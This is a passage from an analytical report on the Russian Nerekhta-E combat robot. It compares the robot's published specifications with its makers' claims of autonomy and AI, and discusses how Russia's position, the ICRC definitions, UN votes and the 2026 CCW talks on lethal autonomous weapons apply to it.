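| Payload | 700 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Drive | Electric motors and batteries | Diesel-electric hybrid |
| Top speed | 30 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Running time | No figure; a range of 40 km implies at least 80 minutes | 4 hours moving, up to 20 hours observing |
| Range on electric power | 40 km | 20 km |
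| Armour | No rating given | Stops 7.62 mm rifle bullets |
| Machine-gun and grenade module | 12.7 mm Kord or 7.62 mm Kalashnikov; AG-30M grenade launcher optional | 12.7 mm Kord and AG-30M, with a ballistic computer and day and thermal sights |
| Anti-tank missile module | Under consideration | Four launch rails for Kornet and Bulat missiles |

On these figures, the plant made the robot heavier and slower, but able to carry more cargo and armour and run for longer. Za Rulem gives a weight of only about 1.5 tonnes, which may be for the bare platform. Adding a tonne of cargo and a 200 kg cargo bed would bring that to 2.7 tonnes, Rosoboronexport's figure for the transport version, but neither source explains the difference this way.

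Za Rulem describes the drive as a series hybrid, in which electric motors turn the tracks and the diesel engine only generates electricity for them. The operator can therefore switch the diesel off and run on the battery alone, which is quieter and, according to Mikheev, makes the robot harder to see with a thermal imager.

Four hours of running time at 20 km/h also limits the range to 80 km, and the actual range would be shorter because no vehicle holds its top speed over mud and craters for that long. The battery accounts for 20 km of the 80, so a robot that has to come back without starting its engine can go only 10 km out. Bendett's danger zone is 10 to 15 km deep, so a quiet round trip from its outer edge to the line of contact would need at least a full battery charge. At top speed, the journey would take 30 to 45 minutes each way, longer than for the faster first version.

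The armour offers limited protection. The magazine Za Rulem says that the hull withstands two common Russian 7.62 mm cartridges, the smaller used in older Kalashnikov rifles and the larger in machine guns and sniper rifles. Lenta.ru repeats the claim but credits Za Rulem, so it isn't independent confirmation. Such armour would protect against small-arms fire and probably some shell fragments, but many FPV drones carry warheads designed to pierce the much thicker armour on tanks.

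The Kornet missiles are a bigger change, because they could let a two-tonne robot threaten a tank from several kilometres away. Boyko says the module supports a "tandem" mode, which probably means firing two missiles at one target in quick succession. He also lists aircraft, helicopters and drones among the robot's targets.

Nerekhta-E has a lighter Russian competitor, the Moscow-built Impuls-M. According to Za Rulem, Impuls-M weighs 850 to 1,000 kg, carries 500 to 1,000 kg and, like Nerekhta-E, runs for four hours. Its armed versions carry a grenade launcher, a 12.7 mm machine gun or Kornet missiles. It is slower than Nerekhta-E, at 15 km/h, and the magazine mentions no armour. But Nerekhta-E weighs about a tonne more, and an army that has learned to prefer small robots might reasonably question whether it needs the extra weight.

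### "The first to pass full state tests"

Mikheev called Nerekhta-E the first Russian ground combat robot to have passed full state tests. His claim seems to conflict with 2019 press reports that the Russian army had already adopted Uran-9. Adoption normally follows state tests, so if those reports were right, Uran-9 probably passed them before Nerekhta-E did.

The word "full" may explain this. The army could have accepted Uran-9 after a shortened set of tests, or journalists could have reported a trial in units as adoption. Uran-9's problems in Syria make either explanation believable. Mikheev may also have been exaggerating to help a sale. He gave no date for Nerekhta's tests and released no findings, so a buyer would have to ask for the report.

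If Mikheev was right that Uran-9 had not passed full state tests, his claim is awkward for his own company, Rosoboronexport. Fediushko reports in *Russia to export armed ground robots* that the company had been marketing an export version of the robot since 2018.

Even if Nerekhta did pass its state tests, that would be little evidence of autonomy. State tests check a weapon against the ministry's written requirements. If those requirements specified a remotely controlled vehicle, a pass would show that remote control worked well enough.

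### "Increased *avtonomnost*"

Mikheev also said that "innovative technical solutions" had increased the robot's *avtonomnost*. The translation "increased autonomy" would suggest that the robot makes more of its own decisions.

He probably meant endurance, the word's other sense. In Interfax's report, the remark comes right after the description of the hybrid drive, and a diesel generator can keep an electric vehicle running longer. The specification also fits this reading, since it lists four hours of movement and twenty of observation. Boyko uses the related adjective in this sense when he gives the "time of *avtonomnaya* operation" as four hours, which would make no sense if the word referred to independent decisions.

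The other reading is possible, since "innovative technical solutions" is vague enough to include software. The robot might, for example, drive itself home when it loses its signal, as Mingaliev says modern ground robots can. But Rosoboronexport did not advertise any such feature, though it would be a selling point after Uran-9 lost contact for long periods in Syria.

### "The use of artificial intelligence"

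The AI claim is even more indirect. Mikheev said that designers had created the robot with a modern concept of warfare in mind, one that involves lower risk to operators, "network-centricity" (units sharing information over a common network) and the use of artificial intelligence. Strictly, he attributed AI to the concept, not to the robot. Nerekhta-E could fit the concept by sending its camera picture to a headquarters where another developer's software analyses it.

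Boyko links the AI slightly more closely to the robot, writing that the developers followed the concept "with an emphasis on" the same three things. After another retelling or two, this could become "an AI-powered combat robot", even if no one had added any new facts.

Rosoboronexport does not specify in either version what the AI does, such as steering, spotting people or tracking a target. It says in the same announcement that an operator controls the complex remotely. Software could still help the operator by marking possible targets on the screen, but Rosoboronexport does not claim that it does.

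The ballistic computer is the most specific piece of automation in the published specification. It calculates where to point the gun to hit a target that someone has already picked. Suppose the operator of a Nerekhta-E aims the Kord at a truck 1 km away, and the bullet takes about 1.5 seconds to reach it. In that time gravity pulls the bullet down by roughly ½gt² = ½ × 9.8 × 1.5² ≈ 11 metres, so the barrel must point that far above the truck. If the truck is crossing at 5 metres per second, it moves 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 metres before the bullet arrives, so the gun must also point that far ahead. A fuller calculation also allows for wind, air temperature and drag.

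The computer's calculation does not depend on who the target is, so it would produce the same result for a soldier and a farmer at the same window. It makes the operator more likely to hit the chosen target, even if that choice is wrong.

### Orders, buyers and combat use

Boyko's headline says the robots are heading for the front line, but the article reports no deployment. Kretsul writes that developers refined some of the July display's robots among the troops, using experience from the front, but does not link this to Nerekhta. Za Rulem lists Nerekhta in a survey of the Russian army's unmanned platforms but does not name a unit that uses it. None of this coverage, which runs to late November 2026, documents a Nerekhta in combat.

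It contains no production figures or adoption order either, and passing state tests doesn't guarantee production or adoption. In 2021 Izvestia reported a decision to order more Nerekhtas for guarding strategic sites, but no delivery is on record. Mikheev's remark about the ministry coming first is weak evidence of domestic orders, because he could have said the same about any Russian weapon in wartime.

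Rosoboronexport named no foreign buyer at the launch, and Lenta.ru's report mentions none. Export interest can also be easy to overstate. Fediushko reports that a Russian government agency announced foreign requests for the export Uran-9, but a country can make a request without buying anything.

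## Nerekhta and the debate over lethal autonomous weapons

Since 2014 governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most proposed definitions of LAWS describe a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Writers on the subject usually mention Nerekhta only as one name in a list, even though it is an armed robot and Russia opposes new rules on LAWS.

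### Where Nerekhta comes up

Bendett, for instance, names Nerekhta with Uran-9 and Platforma-M to show how few robots took part in Russian exercises. A policy brief from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, lists it among several robots that the army might soon buy. The brief also cites Russian sources for the claim that government and military agencies used Nerekhta as a test-bed for "teaming unmanned vehicles with artificial intelligence in combat". This resembles Denisov's description of the robot as a "laboratory" and may derive from it. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that the teaming worked. Chatham House's *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021) judged a few years later that Russia was still a long way from having air and ground vehicles work as a team.

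The undocumented claim about plans for a fully autonomous version comes from *Nerekhta UGV*, an anonymous database entry that classifies the robot as an "Autonomous Ground System". The entry describes the robot as having AI-assisted navigation and being designed to patrol and lay mines autonomously. But none of the modules the plant has described lays mines, and the entry also lists a "remote weapon station", which normally means a gun that a person fires from a console.

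Some of the confusion may come from translation. Russian officials and news agencies call Nerekhta a *boevoy robot*, literally "combat robot", a term that covers remotely controlled machines. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), a report from the American research institute FPRI, gives the plural of this term as a Russian equivalent of "killer robots", or autonomous combat robots. A reader relying on that translation could mistake a Russian news item about Nerekhta for an announcement of an autonomous weapon.

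According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia floods front lines in Ukraine with 20 types of ground robots*, the Ukrainian analytical centre StateWatch had identified 32 models of Russian ground robot by May 2026 and recorded at least 20 in combat. That total does not establish that Nerekhta was one of the 20, but the outlet, which the Ukrainian government backs, adds that Nerekhta, Uran-9, Platforma-M and Marker now have operational roles at the front. This conflicts with the Russian coverage, which documents no Nerekhta in combat, and with the Russian ministry's presentation of Nerekhta as a "promising" model two months later. Deployment at the front would not show that the robot is autonomous, because an operator can do all the jobs UNITED24 Media lists (logistics, evacuation, reconnaissance and fire support) by remote control.

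### What Russia argues

When the UN asked governments for their views in 2024, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance means munitions such as shells, bombs and missiles. Russia also argued that a definition should not rest on functions alone, and that states should not divide weapons into "good" and "bad" according to their political preferences.

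This reflects a worry about weapons that armies already use. Some air-defence systems can detect and shoot down missiles automatically because a person would be too slow. Russia does not want such highly automated systems put in a "special" category that would require immediate restrictions or bans. In a further submission in 2025, it argued that automation allows these systems to be selective and accurate enough to comply with the law.

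In a 2021 paper for the CCW talks, Russia maintained that international humanitarian law, which among other things forbids attacks on civilians, applies fully to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". The Russian Foreign Ministry also opposes "artificial" prohibitions and deadlines.

This argument has some merit. A commander who sends a robot to shoot farmers commits a crime whether a person or a program controls the gun. It is harder to judge a commander who sends the robot to shoot soldiers without knowing how its software tells them from farmers. Existing law requires commanders to take precautions, but it sets no figure for how reliable the software must be or how long it may run unsupervised. Supporters of a treaty want clearer limits for such cases.

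*No New Rules Needed*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, summarises Russia's approach as holding that humans must remain accountable for lethal force and that each state decides for itself how to ensure this. Russia also points to the existing duty to review new weapons for legality, under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. States carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them, so outsiders would probably learn little about how Russia had judged an autonomous Nerekhta.

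Bendett found that, in practice, the defence ministry insisted on human input even as its research bodies discussed eventual full autonomy. He told Breaking Defense in 2021 that this caution extended to the radars that warn of nuclear attack. Russia wanted AI in them, but feared that a system judging by "dry facts" might launch weapons without drawing on an operator's experience. The two positions are compatible if the ministry distrusts its current software rather than objecting to machine decisions in principle. In that case, better software could change the policy, and no treaty would prevent it.

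### Russia's votes

In 2023 the UN General Assembly took up its first resolution on LAWS, a mild text that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. According to the UN record of the debate, the Russian delegate, Belousov, announced that Russia would vote against the whole resolution and four of its paragraphs. According to *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), only Belarus, India, Mali and Niger joined Russia in opposing it.

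Russia's objection was partly about the forum. The Russian Federation (2024) calls the CCW's group of governmental experts the "optimal platform" for the subject and stresses that the group works by consensus. This lets any state block a decision, whereas the General Assembly needs only a majority. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but a large majority can build support for a treaty elsewhere.

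Russia also voted against the 2024 and 2025 resolutions. The United States joined it in opposing the 2025 resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Both countries also opposed a separate resolution on military AI that year, although the United States had voted for a similar one in 2024.

The Assembly votes twice on each text, first in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in full session. The committee totals below for 2024 to 2026 come from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, all by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. The full-session totals come from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the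 UNGA* and the library record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
| 2026 | 163 for | Vote normally follows in December |

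Small changes in these totals mean little. The increase from 161 to 166 in 2024 came from five states, including Botswana and Grenada, that recorded a yes vote only in the full session. The library record for 2025 lists Russia as an additional sponsor of the resolution, probably a cataloguing mistake given how Russia voted.

### Two definitions, one robot

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants new binding rules, uses a different definition. In a March 2026 position paper, it describes autonomous weapons as those that, once someone switches them on, "can select and engage one or more targets" without further human action. Such a weapon strikes when sensor readings match a general target profile, so the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will hit, or when and where.

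This definition concerns only two functions, selecting a target and attacking it, so a weapon can meet it even if a person drove it into position. Russia's wording excludes a weapon if an operator does any part of the job. On a strict reading, even an order to begin the mission might count as involvement, in which case almost no weapon would qualify.

Neither definition covers Nerekhta as documented, because a person drives it, chooses the target and fires. The exporter's reference to artificial intelligence does not change this, because the exporter names no function that the AI performs. The table also applies the definitions to three hypothetical versions of the robot.

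| Version of Nerekhta | ICRC definition | Russian definition |
|---|---|---|
| As documented, with an operator who drives, chooses the target and fires | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drives itself, but an operator chooses the target and fires | Not covered | Not covered |
| An operator parks it at a crossroads, and the gun then fires at any person it detects | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Performs the whole mission with no operator | Covered | Covered |

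The definitions differ only in how they classify the robot at the crossroads, which is as dangerous to someone walking towards it as a robot that drove itself there.

The air-defence Nerekhta that Russia showed in July 2026 raises the same problem in a milder form. The ICRC definition would cover it if its radar could detect a drone and its machine guns could fire without an operator's approval, but no source establishes that it works this way. Even then, the ICRC might not want to ban it. Its general guidance recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and strictly restricting the rest. A gun that fires only at small drones could fall into the restricted group, although it would need safeguards against hitting people behind or below the drone. Russia's objection to a special category therefore has some force, since the ICRC's rules would restrict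 some defensive weapons, though they would not ban every automatic one.

### The argument about new software

Campaigners for a treaty worry that an army could turn a remotely controlled robot into an autonomous weapon by changing its software. Nerekhta-E already has much of the necessary hardware, including sights, a ballistic computer and electronic controls that carry the operator's commands to a motorised gun. A program that recognised targets could in principle send the same commands. The program might need a more powerful onboard computer, but the robot could still look the same from the outside.

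The difficulty of the conversion would depend on what the army wanted the robot to do. Driving alone through woods and recognising an enemy soldier in a farmhouse window would take a lot of work. Firing at anything warm that moves within a marked area would take much less, because the robot could stay parked and the software would not have to distinguish soldiers from farmers. The easiest conversion would therefore be among the most dangerous for civilians, and Russia's definition would probably not cover it.

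Even fairly accurate software could kill many civilians. Suppose that 100 people pass the crossroads, 10 of them soldiers and 90 civilians, and that the software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. On average it would fire at 9.5 soldiers (0.95 × 10) and 4.5 civilians (0.05 × 90), so about a third of the people it shot at would be civilians. If only 2 of the 100 were soldiers, the software would fire at 1.9 soldiers and 4.9 civilians, so most of its targets would be civilians even though its accuracy hadn't changed. A test result such as "95 percent accurate" is therefore little help in judging how safe the weapon is unless the tester also reports how many soldiers and civilians were in the area.

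Opponents of early regulation reply that rules should not rest on capabilities nobody has shown. Nerekhta supports their case. Denisov promised a successor with automatic driving in 2016, and ten years later there is still no documented demonstration of a Nerekhta driving itself or choosing a target. The software argument also applies very widely, because almost any weapon with a camera, a motor and an electronic trigger could become autonomous with enough work, including the remote weapon stations on many armies' vehicles. A treaty that banned every weapon that could be converted would ban much of what armies own.

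The ICRC's definition covers a weapon that can select and attack targets, not one that might be able to after a redesign, so Russia could keep and sell the remotely controlled Nerekhta under a rule based on that definition. The word "can" would be harder to apply if the manufacturer installed automatic targeting and left it switched off. The robot would then arguably be able to select targets, even if every crew used it by remote control. Negotiators would have to decide whether an installed but disabled function counts, and inspectors would need access to the software to find it.

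Waiting for proof is also risky, because the first good evidence of a conversion might come from the battlefield, after the army had bought the weapon and trained its crews and would be reluctant to give it up. The change could also come gradually, as the automatic tracking reported for Kuryer's new sight suggests. The campaigners have the stronger argument about timing, but only if their rule continues to depend on what a weapon does. Nerekhta's record supports acting before such weapons are common, but it does not support a claim that Russia has already built one on this chassis.

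### A stronger case in the air

The V2U, an aerial attack drone that Russia has used against Ukraine, is much better evidence than Nerekhta that Russia has fielded a weapon that chooses its own targets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, has reported Ukrainian technical analysis indicating that the drone can select targets independently.

This evidence is stronger than the promises, sales announcements and journalists' descriptions available for Nerekhta because it comes from examining the weapon. It also concerns the function that matters most in the debate. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in publicising the danger, so independent confirmation would help. Technical analysis can more easily establish what a drone can do than whether a person approved a particular strike.

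This kind of autonomy is also more useful in a drone. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot in the last seconds of an attack, and a drone that can finish the attack alone may still hit a target. It doesn't have to steer around ditches and trees, and its owner expects to lose it, while Nerekhta-E weighs over two tonnes and is meant to come back.

If the Ukrainian analysis is right, the ICRC definition covers the V2U. Russia's definition might not, even if the drone flew its whole mission alone, because a drone that explodes on its target could count as ordnance. Russia's definition could therefore cover a hypothetical Nerekhta but exclude the V2U, the Russian weapon with the best evidence of autonomy.

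### The negotiations in 2026

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement. In September the CCW's expert group, under a Dutch chair, agreed a text by consensus among 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls that text heavily watered down. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of what happened next is the most detailed.

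The decisive meeting was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations. Løvold reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its head of delegation reportedly said later that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

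On the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another to get Russia and the United States to agree. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

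The states therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

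Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as other governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but the treaty would not bind its army unless Russia joined. It could still affect exports of Nerekhta-E. A country that had joined would need to know whether the robot's gun could choose its own targets before deciding to buy it, so Rosoboronexport would have a commercial reason to answer.
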